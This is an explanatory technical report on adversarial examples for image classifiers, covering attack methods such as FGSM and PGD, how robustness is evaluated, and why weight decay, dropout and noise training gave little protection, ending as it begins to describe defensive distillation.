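# Weight decay and distillation as early defences against adversarial examples, and why training on attacks proved more robust

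## Adversarial examples, and how a defence against them is tested

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that someone has changed slightly to make the model give a wrong answer. Most research on the subject uses images. For example, a neural network may label a photograph correctly, then label it an ostrich after a change too faint for a person to notice. Two groups described such errors in 2013, one around Battista Biggio and one around Christian Szegedy at Google. Ian Goodfellow coined the name while helping to write the Szegedy paper, as he recounts in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), a lecture on the field's early years.

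Between 2013 and 2018, researchers tried to remove these errors with methods developed for other purposes. Weight decay and dropout were standard ways to make a network do better on new data. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, came from work on copying large networks into small ones. None of these methods gave much protection once attacks improved. Training a network on attacks newly generated against it gave better protection, which was partial but lasted.

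### What a classifier computes

A classifier takes an input and returns one of a fixed number of classes. It receives an image as a list of numbers $x$, with one number per pixel for grey images and three for colour, usually scaled so that 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. This report refers repeatedly to two datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST contains grey images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of ten kinds of object, each 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers.

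A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds an offset and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces one score per class, and these scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the classifier returns the most probable class. Training requires a measure of how wrong the network is, usually the cross-entropy loss, $L = -\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. Here the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is.

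Training uses the weight gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes, with the image held fixed. The training program computes this gradient, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. An attacker uses the input gradient, which is the rate at which the same loss changes as each pixel changes, with the weights held fixed, and changes the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. Backpropagation computes either gradient with about the same amount of computation.

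Written out in terms of the logits, and rearranged slightly from the version in Croce and Hein (2020), *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, the input gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{j \neq y} p_j \big(\nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_y\big)$$

Following the gradient lowers the correct class's logit and raises the others, each in proportion to its current probability. But if the network gives the correct class a probability extremely close to 1, every term in the formula shrinks towards zero, and a computer with limited precision may round the whole gradient to exactly zero. An attack that relies on the gradient then cannot change the image, even if an adversarial example lies very close to it.

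### The definition, and the budget

Let $f(x)$ be the class that the model returns for an image $x$ whose correct class is $y$. An adversarial example is another valid image $x'$ such that

$$f(x') \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad D(x, x') \leq \varepsilon$$

where $D$ is some measure of distance and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the assumption behind this: a small enough change does not alter what the picture really shows, so it should not alter the answer either. In a targeted attack the attacker also chooses which wrong class the model should return. The ostrich pictures were of that kind. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the shortest change $r$ that would make the network return a chosen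 class for $x + r$. The average distortion over 64 randomly chosen photographs was about 0.0065, on the scale from 0 to 1.

(Goodfellow has since argued for a wider definition, which covers any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, however different it is from an ordinary one. The defences of 2013 to 2018 were nearly all about the narrow sense.)

Three distances dominate this work, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define them for images as follows.

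- $L_0$ is the number of pixels that differ, no matter by how much. Blacking out a ten-pixel stroke of a digit is an $L_0$ change of 10.
- $L_2$ is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squared changes. Turning one grey-scale pixel from black to white has length 1, and so does changing a hundred pixels by 0.1 each.
- $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel. Every pixel may move, but none by more than the limit. A well-known photograph in Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changes class with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image file.

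The choice of distance matters. In the 2018 lecture, Goodfellow searched MNIST for the closest pairs of images with different labels under each distance, leaving out the 1s, many of which look like 7s. He compared these pairs with a 4 that was still a 4 after random noise was added.

| Pair of images | $L_0$ | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 3 and a 7 (closest in $L_0$) | 63 | 4.86 | 1.0 |
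| A 4 and a 9 (closest in $L_2$) | 110 | 2.83 | 1.0 |
| A 4 and a 9 (closest in $L_\infty$) | 121 | 3.82 | 0.76 |
| A 4 and the same 4 with noise | 784 | 4.8 | 0.3 |

The noisy 4 is further from the original in $L_0$ than a 3 is from a 7, and further in $L_2$ than a 9 is. It is closest only in $L_\infty$, because an attacker who can change each pixel only slightly cannot erase a stroke or draw a new one. This is a main reason so many of the later experiments use $L_\infty$, although Carlini and Wagner decline to rank the three metrics and note that none matches human perception perfectly.

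The usual $L_\infty$ budgets are 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255, or about 0.031, on CIFAR-10. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses both. The MNIST budget can be nearly ten times larger because the pixels are practically black or white, and a person can still read the digit. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended models, kept 8/255 for CIFAR-10, added an $L_2$ budget of 0.5, and uses 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. A budget can also be too large to make sense. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, although an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same flat grey.

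Real attackers have no reason to respect such limits, and Goodfellow calls the set-up a toy game that is useful for basic research because it is clear and hard. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, still describe robustness to small norm-bounded changes as largely unsolved.

### Two ways of finding one

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step:

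$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the input gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and makes each pixel brighter or darker by exactly $\varepsilon$ to raise the loss. For small changes, the loss rises by roughly the sum over pixels of the change times the gradient entry. An $L_\infty$ limit lets each pixel change by up to $\varepsilon$ independently of the others, so the attacker raises this sum most by changing every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$, even where the gradient is tiny. The rise is then about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, which can be large across hundreds or thousands of pixels even when each entry is small. An ordinary MNIST network trained by Mądry and colleagues classified 99.2% of test digits correctly, but only 6.4% under FGSM with $\varepsilon =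 0.3$.

FGSM would be the best possible attack if the loss rose in a straight line across the whole allowed region. Usually it bends. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a step size smaller than $\varepsilon$, and the attacker computes the gradient anew at each point $x^t$ along the way. The symbol $\Pi$ stands for the projection: after each step, any pixel that has strayed beyond the budget goes back to the nearest permitted value. With a budget of 0.3, a pixel that began at 0.50 may end anywhere from 0.20 to 0.80. On MNIST Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01, which could carry a pixel 0.40 if nothing held it back, so the projection does real work. They also began from a random point inside the allowed region, since different starting points can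 lead to different adversarial examples. (Despite the name, the attack climbs the loss. It is descent on the loss with its sign reversed.)

### What the attacker knows

Both methods need the gradient, and computing it requires the model. A white-box attack assumes that the attacker has the model's architecture and all its weights. A black-box attack assumes less, perhaps only that the attacker can submit images and see the model's answers. The meaning of "black-box" varies between papers, so it has to be checked in each one.

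Carlini and colleagues justify giving the attacker white-box access by citing Kerckhoffs' principle, an 1883 rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everyone knows how it works. A defence that survives a real white-box attack also survives weaker attackers, but surviving weaker attackers doesn't guarantee that it will survive a white-box attack.

A transfer attack doesn't need the target model's gradient. The attacker trains a substitute model, makes adversarial examples against it, and uses them on the target. Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that this works. They trained separate networks on two halves of the MNIST training images, made adversarial examples for a network from the first half, and enlarged the changes to an average of 0.1 per pixel. A network trained on the other half misclassified 43% of these examples, against 2.7% of images with random noise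 of the same size. Because transfer attacks don't use the defended model's gradient, they also help test for gradient masking, where a defence only spoils the gradient.

An adaptive attack is designed to break a particular defence. If the defence drives the input gradient to zero, for example, the attacker changes the loss function until the gradient is no longer zero. Carlini and colleagues regard adaptive attacks as the most important part of any evaluation. They consider tests with unmodified standard attacks to be of very limited use, because those attacks were tuned on earlier models and can easily fail on a new one.

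### Why a failed attack proves so little

The standard measure of a defence is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every attack within the budget. Clean accuracy is the share it classifies correctly with no attack. Robust accuracy is hard to measure because it covers every allowed attack. One adversarial example proves that the model is vulnerable at that image, since anyone can run the model on it to check. But when a search finds no adversarial example, either none exists or the search was poor.

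If a network classifies 9,000 of 10,000 test images correctly and an attack finds adversarial versions of 5,000 of those, its robust accuracy is at most 40%. It could be as low as zero if a better attack would succeed on the other 4,000. Any robust accuracy measured by attack is therefore an upper bound, which better attacks can only lower. Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact value is NP-hard (no fast general method is known), even for networks with a single layer. Mathematical certificates can give a lower bound, but it is often far below the true value.

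Testing with random noise does not help much either. Szegedy and colleagues found that a network still classified about half of MNIST digits correctly under random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them, while adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large made it misclassify every image. Random noise tests average robustness over many directions, so it can miss the one direction an attacker needs.

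Croce and Hein measured the overestimate by running one fixed set of strong attacks against more than 50 published models. For all but one, they got a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than ten percentage points. Sometimes the overestimate comes only from how an attack is programmed. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, scored attacks by how close they came to the best result that any attack achieved. An automatic version of PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. Anyone testing a defence with the second version would have thought it much stronger than it was.

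Some papers look for the smallest change that produces an error on each image and report the average size, rather than fixing a budget and counting errors. A larger average indicates a more robust model. As with error counts, a poor search makes the model look more robust than it is, because it finds changes that are larger than necessary.

### Overfitting, weight decay and dropout

A network with enough weights can fit its training images almost perfectly in many different ways, most of which do worse on new images. This is called overfitting, and methods that reduce it are called regularisation. In 2013 the two most relevant here were weight decay and dropout.

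Weight decay adds a penalty for large weights to the quantity that training minimises. In the form studied by Krogh and Hertz, in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, it is

$$E(w) = E_0(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda \sum_i w_i^2$$

where $E_0$ is the ordinary training error and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The effect on each update is an extra term $-\lambda w_i$, a steady pull towards zero, so that a weight stays large only if the data keep pushing it up. (This is $L_2$ weight decay. The $L_1$ version penalises absolute values.) Krogh and Hertz proved for linear networks that a small penalty picks out the smallest set of weights that fits the data, and that one of the right size also suppresses some of the noise in the training labels. On a network that learned to pronounce English words from their spelling, it clearly lowered the error on new words.

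Dropout switches off each hidden unit (an internal element of the network) with probability one half each time a training image comes up, so that no unit can rely on particular others. At test time all units are on, with their outgoing weights halved to compensate. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) report in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* that the best published result for a standard network on MNIST was 160 errors in 10,000 test digits. Dropout and a cap on the weights reduced this to about 130, and also dropping a fifth of the input pixels reduced it to about 110.

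There were good reasons to expect these methods to help against adversarial examples too. The errors looked like overfitting, in which a network is right on the data but erratic in the gaps between. Goodfellow and colleagues report that early explanations attributed them to the extreme non-linearity of deep networks, perhaps together with too little regularisation. Small weights seemed the obvious cure, since large ones tend to cause "large changes in output for small changes in the inputs", according to the textbook *Neural Smithing* by Reed and Marks (1999). Szegedy and colleagues added a mathematical argument. The most that a layer can magnify a change in its input depends on the magnitude of its weight matrix, and if the product of these factors over all the layers is small enough, no adversarial example can exist within a given distance of an input.

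Results from the networks trained on separate halves of MNIST had already cast doubt on this. The networks shared many errors, but errors from overfitting should depend on the particular images each network trained on. Szegedy and colleagues, who had trained their MNIST networks with weight decay, concluded that adversarial examples were not just a result of overfitting.

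## Weight decay and dropout in the first experiments, 2013 and 2014

Szegedy and colleagues used very light weight decay in their MNIST networks. The penalty coefficients were 0.00001 or less in the networks with hidden layers. A much larger penalty might have worked, so they also tried large penalties on the simplest model in the paper.

### Three strengths of weight decay

Szegedy and colleagues trained a softmax classifier with no hidden layers, in which each of the ten logits is a weighted sum of the 784 pixels plus an offset. They added the penalty $\lambda \sum_i w_i^2 / k$ to the training loss, where $k$ is the number of units in the layer, and trained the classifier three times, with $\lambda$ at 0.0001, 0.01 and 1. They chose 1, which they call extremely high, to see whether adversarial examples would still exist.

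They then ran their search for the shortest harmful change on the training images. The search minimises a weighted sum of the length of the change and the loss for the wrong class that the attacker wants, and it tries different weightings to find the shortest change that works. Their measure of size is the distortion,

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{784}\textstyle\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2}$$

which is a typical change per pixel on the scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying it by 28, the square root of 784, gives the $L_2$ length.

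| Model | $\lambda$ | Training error | Test error | Average minimum distortion | Same, as $L_2$ length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, no hidden layer | 0.0001 | 6.7% | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| Softmax, no hidden layer | 0.01 | 10% | 9.4% | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| Softmax, no hidden layer | 1 | 21.2% | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 0.00001 or less | 0% | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 0.00001 or less | 0% | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 |

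Weight decay made the classifier somewhat more robust, at first with a fairly small loss of accuracy. Raising the coefficient from 0.0001 to 0.01 increased the average distortion by about 60% and the test error by two percentage points. Raising it from 0.01 to 1 increased the distortion by another 40% but more than doubled the test error, so that the classifier got one unaltered digit in five wrong. Even then, the search found an adversarial example for every training image.

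The two networks with hidden layers made about a fifth as many test errors as the best softmax classifier, but the distortions found for them were about the same size. Fooling the softmax classifier may take larger changes than fooling the networks. The softmax classifier's loss is a convex function of the pixels, meaning bowl-shaped with no false minima, so the search finds the true smallest change. For a network with hidden layers the search is only approximate, and a better one might have found smaller changes.

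Overfitting cannot explain these numbers. The softmax classifier with the lightest penalty had the smallest distortion of the three, yet its error was nearly the same on training and test images (6.7% and 7.4%), so regularisation had almost no overfitting to reduce.

Szegedy and colleagues also tested each model's adversarial examples on the other models. The heavily penalised classifier ($\lambda = 1$) misclassified 22.7% of the examples made for the lightly penalised one, compared with 21.2% of the unchanged images. Examples made for the heavily penalised classifier transferred much better, causing 71.9% and 76.2% errors on the other two softmax classifiers and fooling the networks with hidden layers nearly half the time. Part of the difference is due to size, since these changes were more than twice as large as those made for the lightly penalised classifier. But Gaussian noise twice as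 large again caused only 15.6% errors on the lightly penalised classifier, so the direction of the changes mattered as well.

A theorem from 2015 suggests why a linear classifier can gain only so much robustness before it has to lose accuracy. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, consider a classifier that separates two equally common classes by the sign of a weighted sum of the pixels. Let $\rho$ be the average $L_2$ length of the smallest change that flips its answer, $R$ its error rate, $M$ the greatest length any image can have, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_{-1}$ the average images of the two classes. Then

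$$\rho \leq \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_{-1} \rVert_2 + 2MR$$

The first term depends only on the data. The bound holds for every choice of weights, so no penalty and no training method can get round it. Once $\rho$ reaches half the distance between the two average images, any further gain requires more errors. (The bound covers two classes, and the 2013 experiment had ten, so it explains the direction of the trade and not its size.)

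The same researchers trained several classifiers to tell 4s from 5s, after scaling every image to length 1. A linear support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest gap between the classes, misclassified 7.0% of test images, and the average change needed to flip its answer had length 0.08. The nearest image of the other class was on average 0.72 away. A support vector machine with a cubic boundary had a 0.6% error rate and needed an average change of 0.24, and the most flexible one they tried had a 0.5% error rate and needed 0.32. Accuracy and robustness rose together as the models became more flexible, which gives some reason to doubt weight decay as a defence, since it works by restricting the model.

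### The worst attack on a linear classifier

Goodfellow and colleagues worked out the linear case exactly in 2014, for an $L_\infty$ attacker. They used logistic regression, which separates two classes with a single score. Write the label $y$ as $+1$ or $-1$. The score is $s = w^\top x + b$, with one weight per pixel and an offset $b$, and the probability of the class $+1$ is

$$\sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

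The classifier is right when $ys$ is positive. Its loss is $\zeta(-ys)$, where $\zeta(z) = \log(1 + e^z)$ is the softplus function. The softplus is close to zero when $z$ is very negative and grows almost linearly when $z$ is large and positive.

Changing each pixel by $\eta_i$ adds $y\sum_i w_i \eta_i$ to $ys$. As with FGSM in general, the most harmful choice spends the whole budget on every pixel, which here means $\eta_i = -\varepsilon\, y\, \text{sign}(w_i)$. Each pixel then lowers $ys$ by $\varepsilon |w_i|$, and together they lower it by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, which is $\varepsilon$ times the $L_1$ norm of the weights. The loss under the worst possible attack is therefore

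$$\zeta\big(\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1 - ys\big)$$

FGSM makes exactly this change, so for logistic regression it is the best attack and not an approximation. (Goodfellow and colleagues print the formula with $y$ multiplying the whole bracket. That gives the penalty the wrong sign for one of the two classes, as Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, point out. The version above is the corrected one.)

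Take 784 pixels, an average absolute weight of 0.02 and a budget of 0.25. The $L_1$ norm is 784 × 0.02 = 15.68, and the attack shifts the score by 0.25 × 15.68 = 3.92. An image with a score of 3 belongs to its correct class with 95% probability, according to the model. After the attack its score is −0.92 and the probability is about 28%, so the classifier gives the wrong answer. No pixel contributed more than a sliver of this. The average contribution was 0.005, and there were 784 of them. (On real digits the shift would be somewhat smaller, because most MNIST pixels are already at 0 and have no room to get darker.)

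The shift grows with the number of inputs, while the budget per pixel stays the same. With the same average weight and the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image, the shift would be 15.36. The 2014 paper's main argument was that many inputs and a score that adds them up are enough for a model to have adversarial examples, without any exotic non-linearity. The experiment supported this. A logistic regression model that told 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate got 99% wrong under FGSM with a budget of 0.25.

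### Halving every weight

Shrinking all the weights and the offset by the same factor does not protect the classifier, even though the attack does damage in proportion to the $L_1$ norm of the weights. Halving them in the example reduces the attack's shift to 1.96, but it also halves the score, from 3 to 1.5. The attack therefore still brings the score down to −0.46, and the classifier gets the same image wrong at the same budget.

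| | Original weights | Halved weights |
|---|---|---|
| Score before the attack | 3 (95%) | 1.5 (82%) |
| Shift caused by the attack | 3.92 | 1.96 |
| Score after the attack | −0.92 (28%) | −0.46 (39%) |
| Loss after the attack | 1.26 | 0.95 |
| Budget needed to flip the answer | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The budget needed to flip an answer is $|s| / \lVert w \rVert_1$. Halving both $|s|$ and $\lVert w \rVert_1$, or scaling them by any other common factor, doesn't change this budget, because the decision boundary stays the same. Only the confidence changes. The halved model has a lower loss under attack, so tracking the loss would suggest an improvement even though the number of errors is the same.

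For a linear classifier, the size of the weights matters only during training, where it changes how much each image counts in the loss relative to the others. Galloway and colleagues conclude that weight decay can help only if it changes the weights relative to each other. Suppose that 392 of the example's weights, half the total, contribute only 0.5 to the score of 3, and that the penalty pushes them all to zero. The score drops to 2.5, but the $L_1$ norm drops to 7.84, so the attack now shifts the score by only 1.96. That leaves a score of 0.54, and the classifier answers correctly. The budget needed to flip the answer rises from 0.19 to 0.32.

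For weight decay to help against adversarial examples, the penalty has to remove weights that matter little to the model's answer but help the attacker a lot. Whether it can do so depends on the data. An $L_1$ penalty is better suited to this than an $L_2$ penalty because it tends to set weights to exactly zero, while an $L_2$ penalty shrinks large weights most and seldom removes any.

### A penalty inside the loss and a penalty outside it

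Training logistic regression on its own worst-case examples means minimising the average of $\zeta(\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1 - ys)$. Training with $L_1$ weight decay means minimising the average of $\zeta(-ys)$ plus $\lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$, so the norm is outside the softplus $\zeta$ rather than inside it. Goodfellow and colleagues regarded this as the most important difference between the two methods.

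Inside the softplus, a small change in the norm hardly affects the loss when the margin $ys$ is much larger than $\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$, because the argument is then well below zero, where the softplus is nearly flat. Outside the softplus, the norm adds the same amount to the loss whatever the model predicts. The following comparison of three images with different scores uses the weights from the worked example and sets both $\lambda$ and $\varepsilon$ to 0.25.

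| Score of the image | Ordinary loss | Loss under the worst attack | Ordinary loss plus $L_1$ penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.049 | 1.26 | 3.97 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.12 | 3.92 |
| 9 | 0.0001 | 0.006 | 3.92 |

For the image with a score of 9, the attack cannot change the answer, and the loss under attack is close to zero. Weight decay still adds 3.92 to the loss and pulls each weight towards zero with a strength of 0.25, whatever the score. Training on attacks pulls each weight towards zero with a strength of about 0.18 for the image with a score of 3 and 0.0015 for the image with a score of 9.

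When $\lambda = \varepsilon$, the penalised loss is never lower than the loss under attack, because the softplus never rises faster than its argument. $L_1$ weight decay with that coefficient therefore guards against the attack, but it greatly overestimates the damage the attacker can do. For this reason, Goodfellow and colleagues describe it as more "worst case" than training on attacks.

However, the penalty inside the loss does not always disappear. Multiplying all the weights by ten multiplies both $ys$ and $\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$ by ten, so a model cannot remove the penalty just by becoming more confident. It first has to find weights whose margin exceeds the attacker's shift. Goodfellow and colleagues concede that training on attacks only worsens the fit of a model too simple to find such weights, and Galloway and colleagues argue that their logistic regression model was too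 simple to find them at a budget of 0.25.

The difference also depends on the shape of the loss. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, study models that predict a number instead of a class, with the squared error as the loss. If $e$ is the ordinary error on a data point and $\beta$ the vector of weights, the worst $L_\infty$ attack with budget $\delta$ turns the squared error into

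$$\big(|e| + \delta \lVert \beta \rVert_1\big)^2$$

Squared error has no flat region, so the penalty term $\delta^2 \lVert \beta \rVert_1^2$ remains even when the model fits a point perfectly and $e$ is zero. Training on attacks then behaves much like weight decay. On records of 442 diabetes patients with ten measurements each, Ribeiro and colleagues found that training on $L_\infty$ attacks and ordinary regression with an $L_1$ penalty gave almost indistinguishable weights across the whole range of penalty strengths. They also proved that when there are more weights than data points, training on attacks with a small enough budget finds the weights with the smallest $L_1$ norm among those that fit the data exactly.

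The choice of norm for the penalty also matters. If a linear regression model has the smallest $L_2$ norm that fits its data and the attacker works in $L_\infty$, the bound that Ribeiro and colleagues derive on the extra error grows with the square root of the number of inputs. Matching the penalty to the attack avoids this growth. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (2024) compares penalties theoretically and finds that an $L_1$ penalty protects better than an $L_2$ penalty against $L_\infty$ attacks when training data are scarce and the attack budget is large. The 2014 experiments therefore used the right kind of weight decay for a comparison with their attack. The 2013 table used an $L_2$ penalty, but it also measured the attack in the matching norm.

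### The test on a maxout network

Goodfellow and colleagues expected $L_1$ weight decay to do worse still for deep networks. With ten classes, the penalty overestimates the damage an attacker can do because it treats every class's weights as though they could all be attacked at once, when a single change to the image cannot align with ten different weight vectors. The overestimate is larger in a hidden layer with hundreds of units, so the coefficient would have to be much smaller than the perturbation size it was meant to guard against.

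"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (2014) reports a test of $L_1$ weight decay on the first layer of a maxout network, in which each hidden unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums of its inputs. Training this kind of network on FGSM examples from MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.25 had worked well. A weight decay coefficient of 0.0025, a hundredth of that budget, was already too large. The network got stuck with more than 5% error on its training images, whereas the 2013 networks had reached 0%. With smaller coefficients the network trained normally, but weight decay brought no benefit.

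The benefit they had in mind was fewer errors on ordinary test images. They report no FGSM error for any network with weight decay, including those that trained normally. In this test, $L_1$ decay on the first layer either stopped the network from learning or failed to improve its clean accuracy. One of the smaller coefficients may still have made the network somewhat harder to attack.

Galloway and colleagues list further gaps. The 2014 paper does not give the network's size or depth for this test, how long it trained, or whether the weight decay was combined with training on attacks. It reports one number from one trial. Although its argument starts from logistic regression, the paper contains no experiment with weight decay on logistic regression itself, where the theory is exact and the test would have taken little compute.

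### Dropout

The evidence on dropout is more direct in that it includes an attack. The maxout network in the 2014 paper was trained with dropout and misclassified 0.94% of ordinary MNIST test images. Under FGSM with a budget of 0.25, its error rate rose to 89.4%, and its average confidence in the wrong answers was 97.6%. A plain softmax classifier had a higher error rate under the same attack, 99.9%, but a lower average confidence, 79.3%.

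This rules out dropout as a solution but does not quite measure its effect, since Goodfellow and colleagues did not attack a matching network without it. Szegedy and colleagues had compared networks with and without dropout in 2013, but only on unaltered images, where a small network had an error rate of 1.6% with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with carefully applied dropout. *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (2018) made the comparison under attack. Against attacks of varying strength, several ResNet-20 image classifiers (20-layer networks) trained with different dropout rates did about as well as the same network without dropout. Goodfellow makes the same point in his 2018 lecture, noting that many of the networks in the early attack papers already used dropout.

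Dropout works partly by averaging over many thinned-out copies of a network, which could cancel out the peculiarities of any one copy. Goodfellow and colleagues tested averaging more directly by training twelve maxout networks from different random starts and combining their answers. An FGSM attack on the whole group produced an error rate of 91.1%. An attack computed from only one of the twelve still produced 87.9%, so the networks shared most of their weaknesses.

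### Training on random noise

Adding noise to training images is an old way of making a model less sensitive to small changes. It seems similar to training on attacks, since both show the network altered images with their original labels. Goodfellow and colleagues tested two kinds of noise as controls, either randomly adding or subtracting 0.25 at each pixel or drawing each pixel's change uniformly from −0.25 to 0.25. Error on FGSM examples was 89.4% without noise, 86.2% with random addition or subtraction, and 90.4% with uniform noise. Training on FGSM examples cut the error to 17.9%.

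The random-sign control is the more informative of the two, because the FGSM change is also a pattern of plus and minus 0.25. Each noisy copy in that control used a random one of the $2^{784}$ possible patterns, and none happened to use the FGSM pattern.

Suppose all 784 weights in the linear example have size 0.02. Each pixel then moves the score up or down by 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005. FGSM gives all 784 changes the same sign, so they add up to 3.92. With random signs, the changes mostly cancel. Their sum has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.005 × √784 = 0.14, because the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of terms. To flip an image with a score of 3, the sum would have to be more than 21 standard deviations from its mean.

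Noise therefore adds almost no error for training to correct. The ordinary loss for a score of 3 is 0.049. Random-sign noise raises it by about 0.0004 on average, and in roughly half of the noisy copies it favours the correct class and lowers the loss. The worst-case change raises the loss to 1.26. Goodfellow and colleagues describe training on attacks as searching the noisy copies for those that are hard to classify correctly.

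Fawzi and colleagues proved a general version of this for linear classifiers. They compared the length of the smallest change that flips a classifier's answer with the greatest length at which no more than 1% of random changes flip it. The ratio of the two lengths grows with the square root of the number of inputs, and for 784 inputs their theorem puts it between about 9 and 30. For the linear classifier on 4s and 5s, they measured 0.97 for random noise, about the length of the image itself, and 0.08 for the worst case, a ratio of 12. The gap was nearly as wide for the cubic classifier, which has a curved boundary, at 2.51 for random noise and 0.24 for the worst case. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends the square-root law to non-linear classifiers, provided the decision boundary curves only slightly.

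A network that trains on noise therefore becomes better at something it could mostly do already.

### How little was tried

The evidence against random noise is fairly strong, because the experiments and the mathematics agree and the theory explains why. The evidence against dropout is adequate, given the later comparison, but the evidence against weight decay is thin.

Szegedy and colleagues tried three coefficients, each a hundred times the one before, on a model with no hidden layers. They reported no results between 0.01 and 1, where there might have been a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Their networks with hidden layers all had about the same tiny penalty, so the effect of a larger one could not be judged. Goodfellow and colleagues report one coefficient on one network and mention that smaller ones did not help. Szegedy and colleagues penalised squared weights in every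 layer, while Goodfellow and colleagues penalised absolute weights in the first layer only, so the two papers' coefficients are not on the same scale. Neither paper varied weight decay on a convolutional network, the type that image recognition relied on. MNIST, an easy dataset, was the only one in both tests.

Still, a firm version of the conclusion spread. OpenAI wrote in a general introduction to the subject that weight decay and dropout "generally do not provide a practical defense". Goodfellow was more careful in 2018, saying that a large enough penalty does eventually make a model robust, though with relatively bad accuracy on clean images, and that such claims depend on the problem. He attributed the robustness to the weights becoming small enough. That cannot fully explain it for a linear model, because shrinking all the weights by the same factor does not change which class it predicts.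 The gain in the 2013 table must have come from a change in the relative sizes of the weights.

In 2018, Galloway and colleagues reran the logistic regression test with much heavier penalties and got a more favourable result for weight decay. They say later papers mostly cited the early finding without repeating the test, partly because the inventors of defensive distillation had required that a defence not seriously harm accuracy on ordinary images. That condition rules out the strongest penalty in the 2013 table, which had a 20% test error.

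## Defensive distillation as proposed in 2015

Defensive distillation leaves the weights unpenalised and changes the labels that the network learns from. It adapts a method for making networks smaller.

### Distillation as a way to shrink a network

A very large network, or a group of networks with averaged outputs, is accurate but takes a lot of computation to run. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a small network to imitate a large one. They relied on the fact that a trained network's output contains more information than just the most likely class. Given a photograph of a BMW, for example, a network may assign a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". The ratios between these probabilities show which classes the network treats as similar.

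Ordinary training makes little use of them, because probabilities so close to zero barely affect the loss. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided the logits by a temperature $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ this is the usual softmax, and a higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly. For three classes with logits of 20, 10 and 0, the probabilities are as follows.

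| Temperature | Class A (logit 20) | Class B (logit 10) | Class C (logit 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.000000002 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

The small network trains on these softened probabilities, called soft labels, with its own softmax at the same high temperature. After training, it runs at temperature 1. On MNIST, a large network made 67 errors on the 10,000 test digits, and a smaller one with no regularisation made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft labels at a temperature of 20.

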